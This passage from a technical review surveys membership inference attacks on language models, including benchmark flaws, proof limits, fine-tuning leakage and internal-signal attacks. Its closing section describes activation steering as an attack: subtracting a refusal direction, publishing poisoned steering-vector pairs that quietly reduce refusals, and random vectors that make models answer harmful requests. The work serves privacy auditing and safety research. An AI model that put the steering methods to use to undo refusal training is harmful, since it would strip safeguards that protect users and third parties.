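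In the most realistic setting, each model trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

| Weights in the model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every model size, but its score never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results across sizes and did not establish why they varied so much. When they instead kept the training set fixed at 8.3 million texts, larger models consistently leaked more, so a developer who enlarges a model without adding data should expect more leakage.

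Repeating training texts also made them easier to detect on average, but it did not make the most confident identifications more reliable. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset. Two passes over half the data, with the same total number of tokens, gave an AUC of 0.744, but the second pass brought no clear gain at low false-positive rates. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first of ten passes to 0.797 after the last, but the attack did worse at the lowest false-positive rates in the later stages of training.

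LiRA's most confident predictions were weak evidence of membership. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-weight model's training data, 713 were and 287 were not. Half of the pool was training data, so a top-1,000 ranking raised the odds of membership from 1:1 to about 2.5:1. If only 1% of the pool had been training data, the same evidence would have raised the probability of membership from 1% to about 2.4%.

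Membership was also a poor guide to whether a model will reproduce a text. Hayes and colleagues gave the same model the first 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 texts and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. An attacker would need over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest member. A developer cannot infer from a successful membership test that the model will recite the text, and can infer little about membership from a low extraction risk.

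Training texts were easier to detect if they were longer or if the model saw them late in training. But the results for individual texts were unstable, and just changing the order of the training data often changed a text's verdict from "member" to "non-member".

An outsider could hardly repeat this attack on a commercial model, because building the reference models requires the original developer's training data, training method and budget. Hayes and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on how well attacks that use fewer resources can do in the same setting. The limit is an estimate, not a proven bound, because their attack uses only the loss and they trained no model with more than about a billion weights.

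### Tests that detected dates instead of membership

Before these results, several papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 with attacks that needed no reference models. These papers usually had no random sample of non-members, so they used non-members collected after the model's release. In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the members are Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from 2023 or later. The later articles cannot be in the training data of a model trained between those dates, but the two groups also differ in ways unrelated to membership.

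In *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between member and non-member texts with a classifier that never queries a language model. It counts the common words in each text and learns from 80% of the texts which counts go with membership. On the remaining texts in WikiMIA it reached an AUC of 0.99, mainly by using the counts of years such as "2014" and "2023".

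Such clues are hard to remove. Some of the same researchers had earlier built a collection from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, choosing members and non-members with similar original publication dates. The word-count classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because the library had changed the standard notices at the beginning and end of its files. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book lowered the AUC only to 0.89.

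Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, compared similar "blind" methods with the best published attacks on eight datasets, and the blind methods outperformed the attacks on all eight. The table shows five of the text datasets. The last three were not public, so the researchers had to rebuild them.

| Dataset | Non-members | Measure | Best attack that queries the model | Blind method |
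|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Articles from 2023 or later | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier dates | Papers from the month after the data cut-off | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, adjacent months | Papers from the month after the data cut-off | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
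| Project Gutenberg | Books added after the model's release | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Even papers from only one month apart differed in wording. The papers in the fourth row come from February and March 2023, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a phrase from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

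These results show that the benchmarks cannot separate membership from dates and formatting, but the published attacks may still detect some membership. To test this, Meeus and colleagues ran eleven attacks on random training and test texts from the Pile, a public dataset, using a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. On six kinds of text, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.54. Min-K%, which had scored 0.74 on WikiMIA with a different model, scored between 0.49 and 0.53.

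### Why an outsider cannot prove membership

A publisher who wants to use a membership test in court has to show that the test has a low false-positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can show this for commercial models. The relevant rate is the chance that the test would flag the publisher's article if the developer had trained the same model without it. To measure that chance, the publisher would have to train such models, but it doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training method.

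The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model cannot have seen. If those texts are newer than the article, the date problem returns. Even well-matched texts can give a misleading false-positive rate, because they show how often the test flags unseen texts in one model, while the publisher needs to know how often it would flag this article across models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the article's loss is 0 in half of the models trained without it and 1 in the other half, while every other unseen text always has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would never flag the other texts, so its false-positive rate would appear to be zero, even though it would wrongly flag the article 50% of the time.

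Comparing the published article with unpublished drafts looks more promising, since they share an author, a date and a subject. But other people quote and discuss the published article, so a model may assign the published version a higher probability than the drafts even if its developer never collected the article itself.

Zhang and colleagues propose planting random text in advance. A publisher could add a randomly chosen nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. Later, the publisher computes the model's loss on that number and on 999 others drawn in the same way. If the developer didn't train on the article, the real number has no special status, and the chance that it has the lowest loss of all is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, with N equally likely candidates,

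false-positive rate ≤ k / N

if the test accuses the developer whenever the real one is among the k lowest. This holds for any model whose training was independent of the random choice, so the publisher needs no reference models. Zhang and colleagues also accept hidden watermarks added before publication, and extraction of a long passage that a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

A sound test can still fail to detect training text. Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on random-looking passages that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The attack that compares the model's loss with LLaMA-2's had an AUC of 0.54 for passages planted 10 times, no better than the word-count classifier. The AUC rose to 0.62 with 100 copies and 0.70 with 1,000. Planted passages also don't help detect articles that are already online without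 them.

The argument applies to outsiders testing a finished model. A developer can hold back a random sample of the data before training and run a valid membership inference test, so developers can measure what their models leak much better than anyone else can.

### Benchmarks that repair the flaw

Splitting the data at random before training makes members and non-members similar, but web text is so repetitive that a "non-member" may consist largely of text that is also in the training data, which makes the label questionable. Meeus and colleagues cite measurements on the Pile in which 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia texts also occurred in the training data. For computer code, the figure was 76.9%. If researchers remove the non-members that overlap most, the remaining ones are no longer typical. After strict filtering, the word-count classifier could separate members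 from non-members with an AUC of up to 0.86.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the data at a point during training. The Pythia models were released with their training data, the order in which it was used, and copies of the models saved during training. Wang and colleagues took the copy saved at step 97,000, near the end of the first pass through the data, and treated texts used before that step as members and texts used after it as non-members. The order was random, so the two groups come from the same distribution. Pythia's developers had also removed duplicates from the whole collection before shuffling it. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained several blind classifiers on the texts, all of which had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

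Wang and colleagues tried six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. None had an AUC significantly above 0.5. One attack found 2.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate on the smallest model, but this advantage disappeared on larger ones. The result may slightly understate the exposure of recent data, because the members came from the whole period before training step 97,000 and Hayes and colleagues found that models partly forget early training data. Wang and colleagues did not test LiRA because it required too much computation.

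The benchmark covers only pretraining. Developers now usually add a middle stage with selected high-quality data, then train on conversations and on problems with checkable answers. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) cover all these stages using OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the data for each stage. For every type of text, they collected non-members from the same source and discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-word sequences with the training data. They then searched the training data for members that matched the non-members in length and word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality score. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 on the resulting dataset.

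Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest of the 18 attacks, tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68, with a method that learns from labelled examples. The eight most effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on three sets of curated mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. The subject doesn't explain this difference, since the AUC was only 0.57 on ordinary web pages about mathematics. Repetition doesn't explain it either, since one of the curated sets appeared only 1.5 times on average and was still easier to detect than web text that appeared nine times.

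This is useful to people who check whether models were trained on benchmarks. One of the curated sets was the training portion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that many developers use to compare models. The Zlib attack separated it from unseen GSM8K problems with an AUC of 0.89 on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and 0.99 on the 32-billion-weight one. Model size made less difference for most other text. Averaged over the 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, the AUC rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion weights and 0.61 at 32 billion.

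Shi and colleagues also measured how much the matching mattered by replacing the members with randomly chosen ones. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the simple loss test rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib fell by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. A badly matched benchmark can therefore make an attack look much stronger or weaker than it is, and subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct for this.

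The two benchmarks disagree somewhat about pretraining data, where the best attack in *OLMo-Detect* averaged 0.61. They use different models and texts, but the filter may also contribute to the disagreement. It removes non-members that contain widely repeated passages but keeps members that contain them, an imbalance that Wang and colleagues warn about. A word-count classifier might not detect this imbalance. In both benchmarks, attacks on ordinary pretraining text still score far below the early claims.

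### Why fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning usually uses much less data than pretraining, and developers often train on that data several times. Because fine-tuning is the last stage of training, later training has not overwritten its traces. Fine-tuning data is also more likely to be private, such as a company's emails or a clinic's notes.

The attacker has a further advantage if the original model is public. Its loss on a text measures how predictable the text was before fine-tuning, which makes it a far better reference than an unrelated model. Suppose one document's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.1 during fine-tuning and another's from 1.2 to 1.15 (invented figures). An attacker using the simple loss test would judge the second more likely to have been in the fine-tuning data, but one who compared each loss with the original model's would choose the first, because its loss fell six times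 as much.

Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, apply this idea to diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Their attack finds the 64 tokens that the original model is least sure of, hides them all, and asks both models to fill them in. For each hidden token i, it computes

Δᵢ = log P(token i | fine-tuned model) − log P(token i | original model)

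and averages these differences over the 64 tokens. It limits each one to between −log 1.5 and log 1.5, so that a few extreme tokens cannot decide the result.

Jun and No fine-tuned two models, LLaDA (8 billion weights) and Dream (7 billion), for up to four passes over 1,000 documents from each of six sources. They then tested the attack on those documents and 1,000 unseen ones from each source.

| What the attacker can query | AUC on LLaDA | AUC on Dream |
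|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and exact original | 0.902 | 0.942 |
| Fine-tuned model only | 0.609 | 0.638 |

With access to the original model, the attack found 47% of LLaDA's members at a false-positive rate of 1%, averaged over the six sources. Without that access, a version that compares each token with the fine-tuned model's own alternatives did little better than the best attacks on pretraining data.

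The attack is weaker when the reference is not the exact model that was fine-tuned. When Jun and No compared the fine-tuned LLaDA with a related release instead, the AUC fell to 0.695, and with a smaller model derived from LLaDA it fell to 0.605. A company that discloses which public model it fine-tuned gives the attacker the right reference. If it doesn't, an attacker may still be able to guess the model from a short list of popular ones.

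These results come from diffusion models with small training sets, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary next-token models. But the comparison with the original model works the same way for both. An assessor should assume that a model fine-tuned on private documents is much more exposed than pretraining results suggest.

### Reducing leakage during training

Removing duplicates is the easiest defence to justify. The passages planted in CroissantLLM's training data suggest that a text with a handful of copies is much harder to detect than one with a thousand. The developer has to search the whole collection for repeated text, and exact matching misses paraphrases, translations and lightly edited copies. Looser matching catches more of them but also discards legitimate text that is merely similar. Some texts are distinctive enough to be detected after a single appearance, as the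 curated mathematics problems show, and deduplication does not protect them. It may also remove the repeated passages that a publisher planted to detect unauthorised use.

Training with fewer passes over the data reduces leakage, but the model also learns less. Jun and No measured both effects on LLaDA and averaged the results over the six sources. The second column gives the drop in loss on unseen documents, which indicates how much useful knowledge the model gained.

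| Passes | Improvement on unseen documents | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.002 | 0.526 | 1.3% |
| Two | 0.027 | 0.732 | 9.4% |
| Up to four | 0.100 | 0.902 | 46.6% |

The size of the training steps was still increasing from near zero throughout these runs, so the model learned almost nothing in the first pass and leaked almost nothing after it. In a separate test, a single pass over 6,000 documents from all six sources gave an AUC of 0.747. Developers therefore cannot assume that one pass is safe, and should measure the finished model's leakage using documents kept out of training.

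Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. In training, it limits how much the finished model can depend on any one text. The developer caps the influence of each text on every update of the weights and adds random noise to the total. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

P(model | trained with the text) ≤ e^ε × P(model | trained without the text)

for every possible resulting model. The likelihood ratio in any membership test can then never exceed e^ε, however clever the attack. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7, so a tester who starts with a 1% probability of membership can never get above 2.7%. With ε = 8, the limit is about 2,980, and the same tester could in principle reach 97%. A model with ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, but the guarantee alone promises little.

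The guarantee also weakens when a text appears more than once in the training data. If it holds with ε = 1 for a single copy, it holds only with ε = 10 for ten copies, so developers need to remove duplicates first. Training takes more computation because the software has to limit each text's contribution separately, and the noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare facts that only a few texts contain. The loss is usually greater for small datasets, since there are fewer texts to average out the noise. This is a problem for a developer fine-tuning on a thousand private documents, who has the most reason to use differential privacy.

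## Whether internal signals improve membership inference

The tests in the previous section mostly use a model's loss, but someone who has the weights can also record gradients, hidden states and attention patterns. This extra access can't make the best possible test worse, because the attacker can still calculate the loss. Researchers disagree about whether the access improves it.

### When the loss is enough

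Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, prove that under a certain assumption the weights add nothing. Training is partly random, so the same texts can lead to many different sets of weights. They assume that the probability of ending up with weights θ depends only on the total loss:

P(θ | training texts) ∝ e^(−total loss of θ on the training texts / T)

The temperature T sets how random the training is. Under this assumption, two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally likely.

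Putting a text z into the training set adds one term to the total loss. When the attacker compares the probability of the finished weights with and without z, the terms for all the other texts cancel. This leaves the loss on z and a normalising term τ:

P(z was in the training data) = σ((τ − loss on z) / T + log(λ / (1 − λ)))

Here λ is the share of members among the candidates, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns a score into a probability, and τ is roughly the typical loss on z in models trained without z. The full result averages this expression over everything the attacker doesn't know about the rest of the training data.

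Suppose the typical loss is 2.3, the model's loss is 2.05 and T is 0.25 (invented figures). The first term is then (2.3 − 2.05) / 0.25 = 1, which multiplies the odds of membership by e, or about 2.7. If 1% of the candidates are members, the probability for this text rises from 1% to 2.7%.

The finished model's weights enter the formula only through the loss. τ is difficult to calculate, so LiRA estimates it by training reference models. The theorem therefore shows only that someone who can already calculate the loss and τ gains nothing from also having the weights. It doesn't imply that an outsider can run a good test, and it doesn't cover interfaces that return only text, because they don't reveal the loss.

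### What ordinary training changes

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, argue that the assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The assumption would hold for a procedure that adds carefully chosen noise at every update and shrinks the step size towards zero. Ordinary training uses larger steps and stops after a finite number of them. Suri and colleagues show that the probability of the finished weights then also depends on the gradient and on how the loss curves around its minimum, and an attacker needs the weights to calculate either.

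The attack uses the inverse of the Hessian, a table of numbers describing how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. It multiplies a text's gradient by this inverse to estimate how far and in which direction the text would have moved the weights.

In a toy model with two weights, a text might have the gradient (1, 1), so that both weights affect its loss equally. If the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian gives (0.1, 10). This text could have moved the second weight 100 times as far as the first, because the other training texts constrain the second weight much less. The attack's score combines the loss, the size of this estimated movement, and how well its direction matches the direction in which the remaining training data pushes the weights.

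The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For gpt-oss-20b, that is about 4.4 × 10²⁰ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill about 870 million one-terabyte drives. An approximation called conjugate gradients avoids writing out the Hessian, and in tests by Suri and colleagues it had nearly the same accuracy as the full calculation. But the attacker has to repeat this slow approximation for each candidate, and also needs gradients for all the training data.

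Suri and colleagues trained 128 small classifiers per dataset, each on a random half of the records, so the members and non-members were comparable. The table gives the AUC and the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Loss test | LiRA | Inverse-Hessian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.531, 1.0% | 0.644, 4.7% | 0.703, 13.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.500, 1.0% | 0.568, 2.8% | 0.542, 2.6% |
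| Images of clothing | 0.507, 1.0% | 0.578, 3.0% | 0.594, 4.1% |

The attack beat LiRA clearly on one dataset and narrowly on another. Unlike LiRA, it assumes that the attacker knows the training settings and every other training record. It performs far worse when the attacker doesn't know the other records, so it suits a developer auditing its own model better than an outsider.

To check whether this knowledge explained the gain, Suri and colleagues also gave it to a loss-based attack. On a smaller version of the shopping data, that attack had an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for the inverse-Hessian attack. LiRA had less knowledge but scored 0.767, probably because it used reference models trained with the record as well as models trained without it. No loss-based attack in the comparison had both kinds of reference model and the extra knowledge, so the results favour access to the weights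 but aren't conclusive.

The theorem behind the attack also makes assumptions, including that training has settled near a minimum of the loss and that removing one record barely changes the loss there. Developers of large language models usually train with other methods, such as Adam, and stop well before reaching a minimum. The shopping classifier was also far smaller than a large language model, with only about 22,500 weights. The 2019 theorem is therefore no reason to expect internal signals to be useless on language models, but only experiments on language models can show how much these signals add.

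### Gradients and hidden states

Papers disagree about what the early evidence on gradients shows. Suri and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr among results showing negligible gains from access to the weights. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, credit the same study with significant gains from combining gradients and activations. The 2018 study examined early neural networks, not large language models. Carlini and colleagues, who developed LiRA, found that using the size of a text's gradient raised the AUC but not the more important measure, the share of members found at low false-positive rates.

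*LUMIA* (2024) trains linear probes on the hidden states of known members and non-members. These probes are simple classifiers that use one direction to separate two groups. The tests used texts from the Pile, with non-members removed if they overlapped too much with the training data. On one version of the filtered data, the probes had an AUC of 0.58 on Wikipedia articles and 0.85 on GitHub code, compared with 0.54 and 0.77 for the loss test.

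These gains may have nothing to do with membership. As the work on inversion showed, hidden states contain nearly all of the text that produced them. A probe can therefore learn dates, subjects and formatting from hidden states, as a word-count classifier does from the text. The loss is a single number per text, so it contains much less of this information. When members and non-members differ in wording, a probe should beat the loss test, even on a model trained on neither group. Meeus and colleagues found that filtering by overlap can create such differences.

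memTrace, an attack that Makhija and colleagues describe in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, combines hidden states with attention patterns, and the same caution applies to it. A direct check is to train the same probe on the hidden states of a model that has seen none of the texts. If it still separates the two groups, it is detecting something other than membership.

### Attention patterns

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of membership in how attention changes from layer to layer. One measurement is the average position a token attends to. If a head splits a token's attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 across positions 1, 2 and 3, this average is 1.4. If the corresponding head in the next layer splits it 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 2.4, a shift of 1.0. The attack also deletes or replaces some tokens, or puts unrelated text in front, and measures how far the attention moves.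 A small neural network learns from labelled examples to predict membership from these measurements.

AttenMIA's high scores on WikiMIA are no evidence that attention reveals membership, because counting words does just as well on that benchmark. On WikiMIA's 32-token texts, one version of AttenMIA had an average AUC of 0.990 across five models with 6.9 to 66 billion weights. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 87.3% of members, compared with 6.1% for the loss test.

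Zaree and colleagues also tested three Pythia models on MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile. On the model with 6.9 billion weights, the stronger version of AttenMIA averaged 0.87 over seven kinds of text, against 0.70 for a test based on the loss. They report neither a random split nor a blind baseline in these main tests. Even the loss-based score of 0.70 is suspiciously high, because Meeus and colleagues' attacks on a Pythia model of the same size did little better than guessing on random texts from the Pile. The members and non-members in Zaree and colleagues' test probably differ in wording, which a classifier trained on labelled examples can exploit.

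Zaree and colleagues also ran AttenMIA on Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Its AUC changed by at most 0.02, and on GitHub it stayed at about 0.99. They conclude that deduplication is a weak defence against the attack. However, a classifier that detected differences in wording would give the same result, because removing duplicates from the training data does not change the texts being tested.

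They also used the attack's score to pick out memorised text among 14,000 passages generated by GPT-2. On the 1,000 passages closest to the original web pages and the 1,000 furthest from them, the score correlated with similarity to the original at 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best older method. In one of their two examples of success, GPT-2 continues an alphabetical list of countries. A model could do this without memorising any particular page, so similarity to the original is a poor substitute for knowing what was in the training data.

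### One step of unlearning

G-Drift, the attack that Ranjan and colleagues propose, briefly changes the model. The attacker takes a question and its answer, and records the answer's loss, its logit and the position of the last hidden state along a random direction. The attacker then adjusts the weights by a single step that makes the answer less likely:

new weights = old weights + 0.01 × gradient of the loss

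The attacker measures the same three quantities again, along with how far the hidden state has moved, and then restores the original weights. A simple classifier predicts membership from the seven numbers.

Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with about 1 to 4 billion weights, on the members from three question-and-answer datasets. They then tested G-Drift on members and non-members from each dataset. Its AUCs were between 0.90 and 1.00, while those of Min-K%, the best of the other tests, were between 0.82 and 0.90.

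The choice of non-members undermines this result. Some were facts from after the model's pretraining, and others were questions with plausible but wrong answers. A model can assign a low probability to "Lyon" as the capital of France whether or not it was fine-tuned on the question. Ranjan and colleagues did not run a blind baseline or report the share of members found at a low false-positive rate. Each test set had about 100 non-members, so a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about one non-member wrongly flagged as a member.

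Their own results also suggest that the unlearning step matters little. On WikiMIA questions, dropping every measurement taken after the step lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950 on the Llama model, and by about 0.01 on the other two models. It is also unclear what the step reveals. Ranjan and colleagues write in the introduction that members drift more than non-members, but in the abstract that they drift less. In their measurements, members' hidden states moved slightly further overall but less along the random direction.

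An example in the paper's appendix uses a better design, comparing a model trained on a question about the Eiffel Tower with one that was not. The text is therefore identical and only its membership differs. The hidden state moved by about 0.99 along the random direction in the first model and by less than 0.1 in the second, the opposite of the pattern in the main test. The example covers only one question in three wordings, but a large set of such pairs would show whether G-Drift works.

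### Expert routing

In mixture-of-experts models, many layers each have several feed-forward networks, called experts. A small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Providers may log these choices to balance the load on their machines or look for faults. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such logs reveal what a model was fine-tuned on.

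The attacker needs the logs and the token probabilities for the candidate text, but not the fine-tuned weights. For each expert, the attack averages the routing probability over all tokens in the text. The attacker also fine-tunes copies of the public original model on similar texts. Knowing which texts each copy was trained on, the attacker can use the copies to train a classifier that combines the routing averages with eleven kinds of output-based signal.

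Tan and colleagues tested three models, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and LLaMA-MoE-v2, on arXiv papers, Wikipedia articles and GitHub code. Blind classifiers could barely tell members from non-members. The table gives the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Texts | Outputs only | Outputs and routing | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | arXiv | 86.9% | 95.3% | 8.4 |
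| OLMoE-1B-7B | GitHub | 85.0% | 91.3% | 6.3 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Wikipedia | 93.9% | 96.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | arXiv | 86.1% | 93.4% | 7.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | GitHub | 78.6% | 86.2% | 7.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Wikipedia | 90.7% | 94.8% | 4.1 |
| LLaMA-MoE-v2 | arXiv | 87.8% | 92.2% | 4.5 |
| LLaMA-MoE-v2 | GitHub | 67.3% | 76.6% | 9.4 |
| LLaMA-MoE-v2 | Wikipedia | 82.8% | 89.3% | 6.5 |

The gain appears in all nine combinations, and the blind classifiers' results are good reason to attribute it to membership. Its practical value depends on what the tester wants to know. For OLMoE on arXiv papers, adding routing data to the output-based test cut the share of members missed from 13.1% to 4.7%. But if only 100 of 10,000 candidates were members, the output-based test would flag about 87 members and 99 non-members, and the combined test about 95 and 99. The chance that a flagged text was a member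 would rise only from 47% to 49%.

To find where the signal comes from, Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on the part of OLMoE's hidden states that the router uses. Before fine-tuning, the AUC was about 0.5, as expected for a model trained on neither members nor non-members. After two passes over the data, it was 0.661, whether or not fine-tuning had changed the router. Classifiers trained on a random projection of the same size reached 0.594. Fine-tuning therefore leaves traces of membership in the hidden states themselves, and the router's choices reveal some of them.

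Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, separate the membership information in a model's internal representations from the part that reaches its outputs. They found effects of membership in both after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. In tests involving reinforcement learning, the effects appeared mainly in the step from representations to outputs. Internal signals may therefore help less after some kinds of training than others.

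Limiting the detail in the logs gives little protection. When Tan and colleagues recorded only which experts the router chose, without probabilities, the gains ranged from 2.8 to 10.4 points. Adding random noise reduced the gain on arXiv papers from 8.4 to 5.6 points, with a correlation of 0.92 between the noisy and true values. Stronger noise cut the gain to 1.6 points but lowered the correlation to 0.59. A provider that only needs to balance load across its machines could store totals over many requests instead of a record for each one, which should reveal much less about any single text.

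### Which gains survive a fair comparison

The table shows the evidence from the 2026 attacks. Where it gives two figures or ranges, the left one is for the best output-based test and the right one is for the attack that uses internal signals.

| Attack and target models | Members and non-members | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Random split or blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttenMIA, five models with 6.9 to 66 billion weights | WikiMIA: older articles; articles from 2023 or later | 0.90 → 0.99 | 18% → 87% | Neither; word counts also reach 0.99 |
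| AttenMIA, Pythia | MIMIR: training and unseen texts from the Pile | 0.70 → 0.87 (largest model) | 48% (attack only) | Neither in the main tests |
| G-Drift, Llama-3.2 1B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and Gemma-3 4B | Facts used in fine-tuning; later facts and wrong answers | 0.82–0.90 → 0.90–1.00 | Not reported | Neither |
| Router telemetry, three mixture-of-experts models | Fine-tuning texts; held-out texts from the same sources | 0.983–0.998 → 0.989–0.999 | 67–94% → 77–97% | Blind classifiers near chance |

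Of the attacks on language models, only router telemetry has a gain that survives the check, and that gain is on fine-tuning data, where the output-based test was already strong. None of these studies shows that internal signals improve detection of ordinary pretraining data under fair conditions. Internal signals may still help, since the LiRA results of Hayes and colleagues used only the loss. But an assessor who sees a claimed AUC of 0.99 on pretraining data should first look for a flaw in the split.

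### How an assessor should test an internal signal

An assessor should start with the loss test, which takes little compute and sets the score that any internal signal has to beat. For a fine-tuned model, the test compares its loss with the original model's. The developer should set aside a random sample of the data before training as non-members. A blind classifier should then score close to 0.5 when separating members from non-members. If it doesn't, adding hidden states or attention patterns will make the results harder to interpret.

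With a sound split, the assessor can train one classifier on the output-based signals and another on the same signals plus the internal one. Both need the same training examples and the same unseen test texts. The assessor should also run the second classifier on a copy of the model from before it was trained on any of the data. There, the classifier should do no better than chance.

A comparison of the two tests should report the difference in their detection rates at a fixed low false-positive rate, with its margin of error. Suppose that, among 1,000 members, the test using the internal signal detects 50 that the output-based test missed but misses 20 that the output-based test detected. The gain is 3 percentage points, with a margin of about 1.6 points either way. That margin leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold, which can be large, because with 1,000 non-members a false-positive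 rate of 1% depends on just ten texts. Measuring detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires many thousands of non-members.

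## Changing behaviour by steering activations

To steer a model, whoever runs it chooses a vector v, a layer and a strength a. At that layer, the software replaces each hidden state x with

x′ = x + a × v

and the later layers compute with x′. It usually does this at every token position, including those of the reply. A negative strength pushes the other way.

In the two-number example from the first section, the difference in means was (3, 4). Adding that vector to the harmless mean at a strength of 1 gives (1, −1) + (3, 4) = (4, 3), which is the harmful mean. If refusals depended only on this position, adding the vector would make the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it from the harmful mean would make the model answer requests that its developer trained it to decline.

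### From control to attack

Researchers developed steering as an alternative to fine-tuning that needs fewer resources. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) traces it to methods that adjusted activations using a separate classifier. In 2023, Turner and colleagues replaced the classifier with activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts and adds it to the model's activations as it writes.

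In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged this difference over many pairs, a method they called contrastive activation addition. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, describe the procedure. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers, one that shows a trait such as sycophancy and one that does not. The vector is

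v = average over all pairs of (hidden state at the answer with the trait − hidden state at the answer without it)

The question is the same both times, so most of what has nothing to do with the trait cancels out.

Steering vectors can also make safety-trained models misbehave, as Wang and Shu showed in 2023 with the Trojan Activation Attack. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that even a vector built to protect a model can serve an attacker, because anyone can apply it with the opposite sign.

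An attacker with the weights hardly needs steering, since refusal ablation can change the model permanently. Steering matters more as an attack when someone can influence the vector but not the weights. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes one way to do this. People share steering vectors and the example pairs used to build them, so an attacker can publish pairs that seem to teach a harmless habit, such as writing in bullet points, but have been altered so that their average difference also points away from refusal. If a developer steers a model with a vector built from these pairs, it will write in bullet points but also refuse less.

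### Damage from random and harmless vectors

Most deployers steer for harmless ends such as tone or format, so accidental damage is probably the more common problem. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of vectors not designed to do harm by adding random vectors to models' hidden states. The models were given 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, all of which they refused without steering. With the random vectors, the share of requests answered rose from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

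For a random pairing of vector and request, the rate was 4.6% on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 3.8% on a Qwen model with 7 billion. At the strength used for this test, the Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by less than 1%, so a deployer who checked only general ability would have noticed nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts, so developers like to steer with them. Over the 100 requests, 1,000 features had an average success rate of 4.6%, the same as the random vectors. The two tests used different layers, but in a comparison on a single request with the same layer and strength, the features' success rate was 1 to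 4 percentage points higher than that of random vectors. Knowing what a feature means therefore doesn't ensure that steering with it is safe.

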